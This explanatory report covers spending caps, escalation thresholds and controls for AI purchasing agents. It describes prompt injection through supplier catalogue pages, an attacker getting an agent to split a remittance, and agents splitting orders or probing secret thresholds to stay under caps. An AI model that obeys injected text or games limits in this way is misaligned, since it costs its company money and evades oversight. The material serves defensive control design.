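# Graduated autonomy for enterprise AI agents: spending caps, escalation thresholds and the spread of delegated purchasing

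## What it means to let an AI agent act within limits

Under graduated autonomy, a company lets an AI agent take certain actions without asking first, sets limits on those actions, and widens or narrows the limits as it learns how the agent performs. In purchasing, the actions include placing an order, paying an invoice or changing a shipment, and the limits mostly concern money, suppliers and the kind of goods. Organisations have long delegated purchasing to employees in the same way. A junior buyer, for example, may be allowed to order printer paper without asking anyone, but not a forklift.

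An AI agent, in this setting, is software built on a language model that takes actions through other systems. There is no agreed definition, as IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the work of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, admits. Most agents nevertheless share some independent planning, deciding and acting, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, draw the line at a loop: the model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the result and goes round again. A conventional stock program that reorders 500 bolts whenever the bin falls below 100 also places orders, but it has no such loop. It cannot read a supplier's email about a shortage, look for a substitute and order that instead. An agent can. (Lawyers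 use "agent" for a person or firm that can bind another by contract. "Human agent" or "agent in law" keeps that older meaning apart.)

This report uses a recurring invented example in which a manufacturer lets a purchasing agent spend up to $5,000 per order and $25,000 per week, only with existing suppliers. These amounts are ordinary for human buyers.

### One order, from request to payment

Suppose a maintenance supervisor at the manufacturer needs 40 replacement bearings at $30 each. In a conventional purchasing cycle, the supervisor files a requisition, which is an internal request to buy, and someone with authority over the budget approves it. The purchasing department then sends the supplier a purchase order stating what the company will buy and at what price. When the bearings arrive, the warehouse records a receipt. The supplier sends an invoice, and the accounts department checks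 it against the earlier records before the company pays. The University of South Carolina publishes a flowchart of a similar cycle, in which a $10,000 threshold determines whether a second approver must review the order.

An AI agent can recommend, prepare or execute a purchase, taking on more of the purchasing cycle at each level. It recommends when it compares quotes and names the best one, leaving the buyer to do the rest. It prepares when it fills in the purchase order for a person to release. It executes when it sends the order to the supplier itself. A single agent may do all three. The procurement agent in a worked scenario from *Beyond Task Success* (2026), for example, can search approved catalogues, compare quotes, draft purchase orders and write to vendors.

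A bad recommendation costs money only if somebody follows it. Once an agent can act, its failures become actions, according to *Separating Capability from Permission*, a framework from ExxonMobil (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026). *Redesigning Supply Chains for Autonomous AI Agents* (Zhang, 2026) makes the same point about purchasing, where an agent that places an order "converts intent into economic commitment". Preparing an order falls between recommending and acting. A person still releases the order, but a buyer who releases 200 drafts in a morning has probably not read them.

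The cycle has a safeguard near the end, the three-way match, but it helps less with agents than one might hope. The University of Texas at El Paso's *Three-Way Match Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* describes the usual version. Staff compare the purchase order, the receipt and the invoice, and pay only if all three agree. A mismatch sends the invoice to an exceptions folder, and payment stops until somebody resolves it.

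Matching the order, receipt and invoice protects the buyer against short deliveries and inflated bills, but not against an order that nobody should have placed. If the manufacturer's agent orders 160 bearings instead of 40, and the supplier delivers 160 and bills for 160, the documents match. The order comes to $4,800, so it also falls under the $5,000 limit. The check is weaker still for contracted services with recurring monthly charges, where UTEP asks for one receipt at the start of the fiscal year and afterwards compares only the order and the invoice. Limits on an executing agent therefore have to take effect at or before the purchase order.

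### The delegation-of-authority table

Any organisation with more than a handful of staff has to decide who may commit its money. The standard tool is a delegation-of-authority table, which lists the largest amount each role may approve. Gettysburg College's *Procurement authority* is a typical example.

| Purchase amount | Who may approve it |
|---|---|
| Up to $5,000 | Purchasing cardholders, and other staff whom an approver designates |
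| Up to $25,000 | Department head or equivalent |
| Up to $75,000 | Area director or equivalent |
| Up to $100,000 | Divisional vice-president or equivalent |
| Up to $500,000 | President, or vice-president for finance |
| Above $500,000 | A divisional vice-president together with the president or the vice-president for finance |

Spending thresholds vary by organization. Wittenberg University sets them at $5,000, $10,000, $25,000 and $250,000, and the last requires board approval.

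Besides setting price limits, Gettysburg College reserves certain purchases for named departments, whatever they cost. A department head in the sciences may approve $25,000 of laboratory glassware but may not lease a van, because Facilities Services handles vehicles. Real estate, financial services and temporary staff have similar restrictions. The same reasoning applies to AI agents, for which a "high-impact decision" is one whose possible harm is large, hard to reverse or legally sensitive, whatever the price.

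A second old rule, the separation of duties, accompanies the table. A buyer who could both order and pay could invent a supplier and send it money. The University of Missouri System therefore says that no individual should be able to initiate, approve and review the same action. At Rockefeller University, the Finance Office pays invoices while Purchasing documents the receipt of goods, according to the university's *Two-Way and Three-Way Matches*. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) writes the rules for federal agencies in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), which names authority, custody and accounting as the functions to keep apart. GAO also acknowledges that two or more employees can still defeat this separation by colluding.

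Much of this applies to software unchanged. Reid and colleagues list minimum permissions and the separation of initiating from approving among the practices that organisations can simply extend to AI agents. IMDA adds a rule of thumb that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. Under that rule, a department head at Gettysburg could let an agent approve a $25,000 purchase but not a $50,000 one. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a paper from ChainIT, which sells authorisation systems, describes an agent as "a subject of authority, not a source of it".

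### When the delegate is software

Some of the assumptions behind the old table above fail when an AI agent does the buying. The table sets no weekly or monthly total, which is tolerable with human buyers because they place orders one at a time and colleagues notice unusual spending. A hundred orders of $5,000 come to $500,000, the most that Gettysburg's president may approve alone, yet each order falls in the lowest approval tier. Software could place in minutes what would take a person days, which is why the manufacturer's agent has a weekly limit as well as a limit per order.

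Speed also weakens what auditors call detective controls, which find errors after they happen, as opposed to preventive controls, which stop them beforehand. GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first and notes that detective controls work only if the correction is timely. Zhang observes that decisions that used to take hours or days can now take seconds. A monthly review of purchases loses much of its value at that pace, particularly when one error leads to another. In IMDA's example, a supply-chain agent starts from an invented inventory figure, and later steps reorder far too much or too little stock. Having a person approve every action is not a good solution either, because, as IMDA warns in the same framework, people can develop alert fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has usually been right.

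Human buyers make different sorts of mistakes, but instances of one AI agent share their instructions and underlying model, so a flaw in one is a flaw in all of them. This can undermine the separation of duties if a company has one agent place orders and a second approve them. The control fails among employees when they collude, but it can fail with similar models just because both make the same mistake. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, who found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. That evaluation did not concern purchasing, so the percentage should not be applied to purchase orders, but it does suggest that an agent may miss errors made by a similar one.

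Agents can also be manipulated through the text they read. A supplier's quote, a web page or an email can contain words that a language model treats as instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. Human buyers can be deceived too, but they do not normally follow instructions written into a quote. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a scenario in which a crafted message steers an agent towards a supplier outside the company's verified registry. The agent checks its intended action against company rules, finds the violation and switches to a verified supplier. The scenario illustrates how a design should work but is not evidence that agents reliably catch such messages.

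Finally, the threat of dismissal or liability does not deter an AI agent, as Reid and colleagues point out. Any delegation table relies partly on such threats, because they make a human buyer hesitate over a $4,990 purchase. Staff at Wittenberg University who ignore purchasing policy may lose their authority to request purchases and may have to pay for the purchase themselves. Coconino Community College's *Procedure 202-04 Purchasing Authorization* likewise warns that an unauthorised purchase may become the individual's own obligation. For AI agents, Reid and colleagues want an identifiable party to answer for each agent's actions, the process it carries out and the guardrails around it. The threat of penalties then applies to whoever set the limits, and the limits themselves have to prevent purchases that fear of consequences used to discourage.

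### Execute, escalate, never

An agent may execute some actions without prior approval, must escalate others, and may never take the rest. Escalating means stopping the action and passing the decision to a person or system with more authority. The person who makes that decision is the reviewer. An execution right is permission to carry out one type of action without prior approval. An agent's standing authority consists of all the execution rights it holds at a given time, with their limits.

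For the manufacturer's agent, the split might look like this.

| Group | Actions |
|---|---|
| May execute | Orders up to $5,000 from an existing supplier, while the week's total stays within $25,000 |
| Must escalate | A $7,200 order; an order that would take the week's total past $25,000; a purchase from a company not yet on the supplier list |
| May never take | Adding a supplier to the list; changing a supplier's bank details; approving payment for its own orders; changing its own limits |

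de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, a paper from the bank Santander's AI laboratory, give the split a formal statement. Let *D* be the set of all decisions in the agent's domain. A first filter removes whatever the institution forbids outright and leaves a smaller set, *D′*. A second filter keeps only the part of *D′* that the agent's role, its authority and the risk of the situation currently allow. They call what remains the effective decision space. The agent acts freely inside it, escalates anything that lies in *D′* but outside it, and never takes an action that lies outside *D′*.

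Because the first filter applies before any action is escalated, a reviewer cannot approve an action it has removed. If the manufacturer's agent receives an email requesting a change to a supplier's bank details, a hurried manager cannot approve the change, and a person has to make it by another route. The second filter's result depends on circumstances. A $3,000 order on Monday morning goes straight to the supplier, but the same order on Friday, after $23,000 of purchases that week, goes to a reviewer.

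*Think Before You Act* gives a simple example of the middle group. An agent is about to submit a $45,000 order to a verified supplier, which exceeds the $10,000 threshold. The system suspends the order, and the supply chain manager reviews and approves it before it goes out.

Dayos, a Singapore automation company whose case IMDA describes, applied the split to internal IT requests. It scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, on its own, with a sample audited every two weeks. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve before anything runs. The agent does not handle the last 10%, which includes security changes and production deployments. The criteria do not include money,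 so a company that used the method for purchasing would need to add it. The restriction on the last group is also less strict than Santander's, since Dayos plans to reconsider some of those actions as safeguards improve.

### Capability and permission

An AI agent that can write a purchase order for $500 can also write one for $50,000, but a company may still have excellent reasons to limit it to a few thousand dollars. Judging an agent's capability, or what it can do, requires different evidence from deciding its permission, or what it may do.

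Zheng and colleagues base their framework on the distinction between what an agent can do and what it is allowed to do, and they rate the two on separate scales. They compare this with employment, where a person may be fully able to do a task and still need approval for it. An agent's capability determines the highest level of permission it can have. The organisation then chooses a level at or below that limit according to the possible harm, how easily someone could reverse it, and who will answer for it. A less capable system may get more freedom than a stronger one if its task is narrow enough.

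ExxonMobil gave two deployed AI systems one step less autonomy than they could handle because of the consequences of a mistake. The first system finds gaps in drilling-sensor data, diagnoses the cause and can run the repair job. A human supervisor must approve consequential repairs because an unsupervised job could corrupt other data downstream. The second system helps engineers who must review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It could carry out multi-step tasks, but it only advises because nobody can correct a wrong equipment size once the equipment is down the well.

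Confusing an agent's capability with its authority often leads people to assume that a completed task was done properly. The procurement agent in *Beyond Task Success* could obtain the right goods and still break approval policy or exceed its access rights. A test that checked only whether the goods arrived would miss these violations. The confusion can also do harm later if the manufacturer moves its agent to a stronger model, because that upgrade alone should not change the $5,000 limit. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues hold that no agent earns authority automatically, however good its record, and that somebody must approve any increase in writing.

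## How spending caps work and how much loss they allow

A spending cap limits the money an agent may commit. The manufacturer's agent has two, $5,000 per order and $25,000 per week, because each stops a mistake that the other would allow. If the agent orders 400 bearings instead of 40, at $30 each, the order comes to $12,000 and the per-order cap blocks it. If the agent repeats the correct $1,200 order every hour, each order is under the per-order cap, and only the weekly cap stops the agent, after 20 orders.

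### Kinds of cap

Companies can also combine caps in other ways. Dakota's *Get a mandate's remaining budget (BETA)*, the documentation of a payment service for agents, lists limits on the amount paid and the number of payments, for each payee and for all payees together. These limits can apply per day, week or month, or for the whole life of the authorisation. The table below adds three more caps to the running example.

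| Cap | Example | What it stops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per order | $5,000 | A misplaced zero | The same bad order, repeated |
| Per period | $25,000 a week | A runaway series of orders | A modest overcharge, week after week |
| Per supplier | $8,000 a week with any one supplier | One dishonest supplier taking the whole budget | Bad orders spread over many suppliers |
| Number of orders | 15 a week | A burst of tiny orders | A few big ones, since 15 orders of $5,000 make $75,000 |
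| Total across agents | $100,000 a week for ten agents | The same fault draining ten budgets at once | One faulty agent using up the others' money, unless it also has its own cap |

A per-order cap is weak on its own. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that may reorder supplies for up to 50,000 Indian rupees at a time. Text on one supplier's catalogue page instructs the reader to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows the instruction and pays 20% above the market price on forty orders before the monthly review. If every order is at the cap, the agent spends 2 million rupees without exceeding its limit, and about 333,000 of that is overcharge.

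Per-supplier caps have a different weakness, because the total an agent can spend grows with the number of suppliers. If the manufacturer had no weekly total and allowed $5,000 a week with each of 20 suppliers, the agent could spend $100,000 a week. Adding four suppliers would raise that to $120,000, although nobody had approved a higher limit. Dakota's *Amend a mandate* deals with this by blocking new payees unless the customer also sets an overall ceiling. Replacing one payee with another counts as an addition, because the new payee has an unspent budget.

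The same problem arises when agents delegate to other agents. If a purchasing agent with $25,000 hands part of its work to a helper that gets its own $25,000, the company has doubled its risk without deciding to. *Concordat* (2026), a programming framework for agents, subtracts the helper's allowance from the first agent's, so the two cannot spend the same money. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so an agent could hand over minus $1,000 and end up with $1,000 more than it started with. The next version fixed the error.

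Any sensible set of caps will allow some losses. Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), in *Agent Money Benchmark*, gave 12 AI models small budgets for buying data from simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. Of the 175 payment runs that failed, 110 failed mainly because the agent paid twice for the same thing or paid more than the listed price. In one task with a budget of 2.4 cents, a seller asked for a second payment for a filing that the agent had already bought. Claude Opus 5.5 refused, bought the filing from another seller and spent 2.2 cents in total. Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid the extra tenth of a cent and failed the task, even though it spent only 1.3 cents in total. Chen and colleagues recommend checking receipts and listed prices before each payment, which would catch both kinds of error at any amount.

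### The most a fault can cost

A company can work out the worst case for a set of caps before it switches the agent on:

*maximum exposure = cap per period × number of periods before someone notices the fault × number of agents with separate caps*

If an agent has a cap of $25,000 a week, a fault that goes unnoticed for four weeks can cost up to $100,000. The same fault in ten such agents can cost up to $1 million, and a catalogue page that misleads one instance of an agent may well mislead the other nine. If the ten agents shared a single cap of $100,000 a week, the maximum loss over four weeks would be $400,000.

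The period a cap covers matters as much as the amount. *Provable Compliance* (2026) gives the example of a procurement agent with the same two figures as the manufacturer's, but its $25,000 cap is monthly. Four weeks of undetected error would then cost at most $25,000, or $50,000 if they spanned two calendar months.

A cap that resets on a fixed date can allow an extra period's spending during a fault. Suppose the manufacturer's $25,000 weekly budget resets every Monday, and a fault begins on a Wednesday and lasts 28 days. The fault touches five calendar weeks, so the agent can spend up to $125,000. A rolling cap, which always counts spending over the previous seven days, would limit the total to $100,000. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, uses rolling daily, weekly and monthly totals.

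Changing a cap can also accidentally reset the count of money spent. Dakota's customers once had to cancel a limit and create a new one to change it, and the new limit started with nothing spent. An agent that had used 9,000 of a monthly 10,000 and then moved to a limit of 20,000 could spend the full 20,000. Under the current system, past spending carries over, so the agent would have 11,000 left. A company that often adjusts its agents' limits should check whether its own software carries over past spending.

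Maximum exposure is the most money an agent can commit, so the actual loss will usually be smaller. The manufacturer can return surplus bearings, and on an overpriced order it loses only the excess. But maximum exposure doesn't include harm that has little to do with price, and spending caps don't limit it. For example, a $40 seal of the wrong type can stop a production line for a day.

A company can reduce its exposure by lowering the cap or noticing faults sooner. Halving either the cap or the time to notice a fault halves the maximum loss, but a lower cap also blocks good orders. *APEX* (2026) tested a spending policy in a system that lets agents pay for online services. The policy cut total spending by 27.3%, but only 52.8% of requests succeeded, because it blocked those that would have exceeded the budget. If the manufacturer had someone check the agent's orders every Friday rather than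 once a month, the exposure would fall from about $100,000 to about $25,000 without blocking any orders. This works only if the check can reveal the fault, which the three-way match often cannot.

### What counts against the cap

Many suppliers send an invoice and allow 30 days for payment. If the manufacturer's weekly cap counted only payments, the agent could place $5,000 orders for a month before the first one counted against it. The cap therefore has to count each order when the agent places it.

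Dakota's service similarly counts payments that an agent has scheduled but not yet sent. In its example, an agent with a monthly limit of 20,000 has paid out 4,500 and scheduled another 1,000, which leaves 14,500. A payment due next month counts against next month's budget, and an overdue one counts against the current month's. Counting by due date is reasonable for payments the company can still cancel, but it would be risky for purchase orders, because an agent could fill a year of monthly budgets in one afternoon and the suppliers might start work at once.

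*APEX* takes the opposite approach and counts only completed payments, so requests that never lead to a payment do not use up the day's budget. This is sensible where payment follows a request within moments, but not for a factory with 30-day payment terms.

Even a cap that counts open orders can fail if two orders arrive together. Suppose an agent has spent $22,000 this week and submits two $3,000 orders at once. Both pass because each is checked against the same remaining $3,000, and the total reaches $28,000, which is $3,000 over the cap. *AESP* prevents this by checking the budget and reserving the money in one step, with no other request processed in between. *Provable Compliance* also reserves room under the cap before a payment goes out. Dakota warns that its own budget report reserves nothing, so another payment may use up the remaining money after an agent reads the report but before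 it pays.

An agent may not be reliable enough to keep the running total itself. In *Bank-World*, Rupawalla (2026) tested four leading models on simulated banking work, including a task that required them to work out how much a borrower could still pay its suppliers. All four failed the check on that amount in all eight of their attempts. In the attempt that Rupawalla traced, the agent read how much of the loan the borrower had already drawn but left it out of the calculation.

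A missing total is also dangerous. In *DEPUTYBENCH*, Zhao and Lin (2026) gave six models a task in which permission to send data across a border depended on a cumulative count. Agents went ahead in 2 of 18 runs when the records showed that the action was not permitted, and in 26 of 36 when the researchers removed the deciding records. The task concerned privacy, not money, and had the worst result of the 27 tasks compared in this way, but a weekly spending cap depends on the same kind of running total. Dakota's software treats a total it cannot compute as a budget of zero and refuses the payment, which is the safer default.

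A company also has to decide which costs count toward a cap. For imported goods, the relevant figure may be the landed cost, meaning the price plus freight, duty and other charges. A purchasing cap normally excludes the cost of running the agent. In the research part of *Agent Money Benchmark*, Claude Fable 5.2 spent on average less than one cent per question on data and $2.20 on computation, and the budget covered only the data. Computation would be a much smaller share of spending for a manufacturer buying thousands of dollars' worth of parts, but an agent stuck in a loop can still run up a large bill without buying anything. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets for model use. The consultancy Bain recommends hard caps on these costs as well, enforced by the platform that runs the agents.

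### Splitting orders to stay under a threshold

An agent can get around any per-order cap by splitting a large order into smaller ones. The manufacturer's agent must escalate a $7,200 order, but it may place two $3,600 orders without asking anyone. It may do this with no intent to deceive, simply because its task is to get the parts by Friday and it finds that two small orders arrive on time while one large order waits for a manager. The weekly cap limits the loss, because the agent cannot spend more than $25,000 a week however it divides its orders.

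Plenty of evidence shows that people respond to thresholds. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, studied a Czech reform that let public bodies choose which firms to invite for contracts below new thresholds. Contract values then piled up just below those thresholds, a pattern economists call bunching, mostly in construction and services and less in goods. Among the manipulated contracts, the chance that a contract went to an anonymous firm, one that can hide its owners, tripled.

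Bunching alone does not prove manipulation, because people also like round numbers. In *Discretion at the Margin*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) could separate the two explanations in Colombia, where the thresholds depend on each public body's budget and move every January with the minimum wage. They found 49,631 more purchases just below the small-purchase threshold than a smooth distribution would put there, equal to 86% of all purchases in the last 5% below it. They found no excess at the previous year's threshold. The excess had moved with the threshold, which a preference for round numbers would not explain.

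In Colombia, contracts above a second, higher threshold must go to open tender. Contracts that buyers had kept just below it attracted an average of 3.52 bidders, compared with 6.97 for those just above it, and got discounts of 4.6% rather than 8.7%. Of the contracts kept below the threshold, 46.2% later exceeded it, because Colombian law allows additions of up to half the original value after the award. The manufacturer's agent could exceed its cap in the same way by placing a $4,900 order and later raising the quantity, so a change to an order has to pass the same cap as a new one.

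Splitting explains little of the Colombian excess. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño looked for other purchases by the same body, in the same product family, within 45 days. Purchases just below the threshold were no more likely to have a related purchase of this kind than those far below it. They were slightly more likely to have one from the same supplier, by 0.6 percentage points on a base of 2%. Purchases whose stated value was reduced from above the threshold accounted for about 31% of the excess. The rest may be purchases that buyers moved from other procedures into the quick one, but the study did not test this directly.

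Most of these thresholds determine how a public body must buy. *Recurrent losers* (2026), a study of public works contracts in the Philippines, reports a similar pattern for approval ceilings, which are closer to an agent's cap. The study looks for cover bidding, in which a firm submits a bid meant to lose so that the winner appears to have competition. In the most recent period, 22% of contracts had budgets just below an official's approval ceiling when a habitual loser bid alongside the habitual winner, compared with 10% in markets without that bidding pattern.

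These human figures do not transfer to software. They reflect motives such as favouring suppliers and disliking paperwork, which vary from place to place. In Colombia, bodies run by elected mayors and governors bunched more than national agencies did. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, citing a study by Coviello and colleagues, report that in Italy appointed administrations manipulated values but elected ones did not.

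No study appears to have measured how often AI agents split orders without being prompted. *FinVault* (2026), a set of safety tests for financial agents, includes one case in which an attacker got an agent to split a remittance of 1,000,000 into ten parts by presenting the request as a test. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) tested whether software can detect splitting. Their detectors flagged 53% of 30 simulated sessions with split payments and 6.5% of honest sessions, but caught none of the sessions in which the agent rotated between payees. A language model that read the agents' stated reasoning did well on one explicit example, a plan to split a payment into three to stay under the limit, but an agent may not state its plan so clearly.

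Public procurement law commonly forbids splitting. The European Union's 2014 procurement directive bars public bodies from subdividing a purchase to escape its rules unless they have objective reasons, and US federal rules have long prohibited buyers from breaking up a requirement merely to stay under a threshold. Both tests depend on the buyer's reasons, which are hard to establish for an AI agent. Adding up related orders is easier. The manufacturer could borrow the Colombian researchers' method and escalate whenever orders for the same kind of part within 45 days total more than $5,000. This would also flag honest repeat orders, so the company would need to exempt items it buys every week.

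A company could also keep the threshold secret. *Searching for Smurfs* (2023) examined a bank with a confidential threshold for flagging suspicious transactions. When the bank changed the threshold, its customers' transactions did not shift, which suggests that criminals had not discovered it. A purchasing agent could discover a threshold more easily. If the system rejects an order for $5,100 and accepts one for $4,900, the agent can infer that the threshold lies between those amounts.

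### Limiting the number of corrections

A cap on amounts can also be the wrong tool when an agent is allowed to correct payments that the company has already approved. In *ActWithin*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the ExxonMobil researchers) calculate how much money can then go to the wrong recipients. In their example, an agent must make four payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. Before the agent starts working unsupervised, the payer approves the original recipients, one alternative recipient for each payment, and a rule that at most one payment may switch to its alternative. This permits five plans, one with no correction and four with a single correction.

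Now suppose the business decides to send the 12-unit payment to the alternative recipient. The payments are due, but the system that releases them cannot yet verify which plan is current. An attacker has taken control of the agent. The attacker can send only payments with valid signatures and approved recipients, but can mix payments from different plans.

The payer could try to contain this by capping the amount of corrections. The cap must be at least 12 units for the agent to carry out the plan that corrects the largest payment, but a cap of 12 would also allow all three smaller corrections. Limiting the agent to one correction would prevent it from making all three.

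| Limit on corrections | What the attacker sends | Units paid wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 12 units in total | The 12 units to the old recipient, and all three 4-unit payments to their alternatives | 24 |
| One correction | The 12 units to the old recipient, and one 4-unit payment to its alternative | 16 |

Under the amount cap, the entire batch goes to the wrong recipients. The count limit saves 8 units, and no other rule can do better with the same information. The system has to allow the approved plan in which only the second payment changes, because that plan may be the correct one. If an attacker sends exactly those payments when the first payment should have changed, the system receives the same requests in the same order. Blocking them would also block an honest agent carrying out the approved plan, so the system must let them through. The old 12-unit payment and the changed 4-unit payment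 are then both wrong, for a loss of 16 units.

The same reasoning works for larger batches. Let *n* be the number of payments and *q* the number of corrections allowed, and assume that a correction changes the recipient but not the amount. Under the count limit, the worst case is the sum of the 2*q* largest payments, since at most *q* payments can wrongly go to an old recipient and at most *q* can wrongly go to an alternative. Under the amount cap, the attacker can again misdirect the *q* largest payments, and can then add any group of the remaining payments that fits under the cap. The count limit reduces the worst case by at most this fraction:

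*(n − 2q) / 2(n − q)*

With four payments and one correction, the reduction can be at most one third. The example reaches this limit, since 8 is a third of 24. The reduction stays below one half for any batch size. There is no reduction if the payments are equal in size, or if the agent may correct at least half of them.

The gains are smaller with less convenient amounts. Zheng and colleagues took 356,613 amounts from simulated bank transactions, grouped them into batches of 16, 32 or 64, and allowed corrections to a quarter of each batch. The count limit reduced the total worst-case loss by 16.23% to 16.88%, about half of the theoretical maximum for those batches. On 1,980 amounts from a catalogue of test scenarios, the reduction was 10.12% to 12.52%. When they kept the catalogue's original payment sequences and allowed only one correction in each, the reduction fell to 2.69%. A small reduction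 is expected with one correction, because the saving cannot exceed the difference between the two largest payments, which are often close in a long list.

A further test ran both limits in existing payment software, on a batch of eight payments with two corrections allowed. The stricter count limit reduced the worst wrong total by 13.74% without blocking the honest agent, since all 37 permitted plans went through under either limit.

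These figures depend on several assumptions. The attacker controls the agent but not the software that counts and releases the payments. All the payments draw on one shared count, and a new signature on an old authorisation does not reset it. The payments fall due before the system can learn which plan is current, and the attacker has time to mix them. The researchers constructed the recipients and the corrections, so the percentages describe how certain sets of amounts behave. They do not estimate how much real companies would save or how often an attacker takes over an agent.

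This delay occurs in ordinary business. Zheng and colleagues cite an audit of the City University of New York, which had issued a replacement cheque but not yet stopped the original when someone cashed it. The university never recovered the $544. If a trusted check of the current plan arrives before payments are due, the system can refuse the wrong ones, and the loss is zero. A company whose correction arrives late should therefore hold every payment that can wait and rely on a count limit only for those that cannot. In the eight-payment batch, the count limit had no advantage over the amount cap when four or fewer payments had to go out early.

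## When an agent should stop and ask

Whether a spending cap should be $2,000, $5,000 or $20,000 depends on how likely the agent is to make a mistake, how much the mistake would cost, and how much it costs to have a person check. Together, these factors determine the escalation threshold, the point beyond which the agent must stop and ask a person.

### The basic rule

Suppose the manufacturer's agent has prepared an order and has a probability *p* of being right. If it places the order, the company loses an amount *L* whenever the order is wrong, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *L*. If it asks first, the company pays *c* for the reviewer's time, whether or not anything was wrong. Asking is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × *L* is greater than *c*, so the agent should ask when

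*p* < 1 − *c*/*L*

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that no other threshold has a lower expected cost, provided the agent's estimate of *p* is accurate. They count only the reviewer's time as the cost of asking. But reviewers also miss errors, and miss more as they tire, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) assumes in its model.

Suppose a review takes half an hour of a buyer's time at $80 an hour, so it costs $40. If the agent gets 2% of its orders wrong, a review is worth its cost when a wrong order would lose more than $2,000, because 2% of $2,000 is $40. Below that, accepting the occasional loss is cheaper.

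The same calculation can show how accurate an agent must be to justify a given limit. If a wrong order is a total loss, letting the agent place $5,000 orders alone makes sense only if it is right at least 99.2% of the time on orders of that size, since $40 is 0.8% of $5,000. A company that chose $5,000 because its junior buyers have that limit is assuming the agent is that accurate, probably without noticing.

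| Share of orders the agent gets wrong | Ask above this price if a wrong order is a total loss | Ask above this price if a wrong order loses 20% of its price |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $800 | $4,000 |
| 2% | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| 0.8% | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| 0.1% | $40,000 | $200,000 |

The company has to measure the error rate on its own orders, and rare errors take many orders to measure.

### Returns, refunds and delay

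Companies can recover part of the price of most wrong orders. If the supplier takes back unwanted bearings and the company loses 20% of the price in restocking fees and freight, a wrong $5,000 order costs $1,000, and the accuracy the agent needs falls from 99.2% to 96%. If the supplier accepts only half of such returns, the average loss is $3,000 and the agent needs 98.7%. The refund also depends on someone finding the mistake before the return period ends.

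Other mistaken purchases lose the company more than the purchase price. If the wrong $40 seal costs the company $20,000 in lost production, the agent should order the seal without asking only if it is at least 99.8% sure it has the right one, which is a stricter standard than for a $5,000 box of bearings.

Waiting for a reviewer can have a cost of its own. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, derive a threshold that includes the benefit of acting. In money, let *b* be what the company gains only if the agent acts correctly now. The agent should then act when

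*p* ≥ (*L* − *c*) / (*L* + *b*)

Without such a benefit, this reduces to the basic rule. If the supplier offers $500 off a $5,000 order until midnight and nobody can review it before then, the required accuracy drops from 99.2% to 90.2%. Suppliers can invent deadlines to lower this requirement, so a company should count only benefits it can verify, or leave *b* out.

Overconfidence lowers all these thresholds in practice. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that if an agent overestimates its accuracy by a fixed amount, its real threshold falls by the same amount. An agent with a threshold of 99.2% that is overconfident by one percentage point will act when its true accuracy is only 98.2%. On a nonreturnable $5,000 order, the expected loss is $90, more than twice the cost of the review it skipped.

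### What models do when they may choose

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tested how eight language models make this choice, using records of human decisions. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender had approved a loan, whether people would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. A fifth set, of moral dilemmas, served as a side check. Most prompts gave the accuracy of a simple prediction rule, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. After predicting, the model chose whether to implement its answer or escalate it to a person.

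The researchers used these choices to estimate each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. The last column below gives the loss that would justify each threshold under the basic rule if a review cost $40.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Loss that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | $85 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | $91 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | $211 |
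| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | $267 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | $444 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | $500 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if it were always right. None of these thresholds is a mistake in itself, because the prompts stated no costs. But a company that left the decision to the model would get a very different policy from GPT-5-mini than from GPT-5-nano, and neither the size of a model nor its maker predicts how cautious it will be. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini was less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

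To estimate the models' confidence in their own accuracy, the researchers removed the accuracy figure and compared the new escalation rates with the old ones. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Averages can hide large errors in both directions. On average, GPT-5-mini behaved as if it were right 80% of the time, close to its actual 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 points on some loan decisions and overestimated it by up to 27 points on some comments. Mixtral 8x7B greatly overestimated its accuracy but still escalated most decisions.

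The researchers then told two models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, which makes a 75% chance of being right the threshold for answering. They also let the models reason longer before answering. The table shows how often each model made the better choice by that measure.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
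| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

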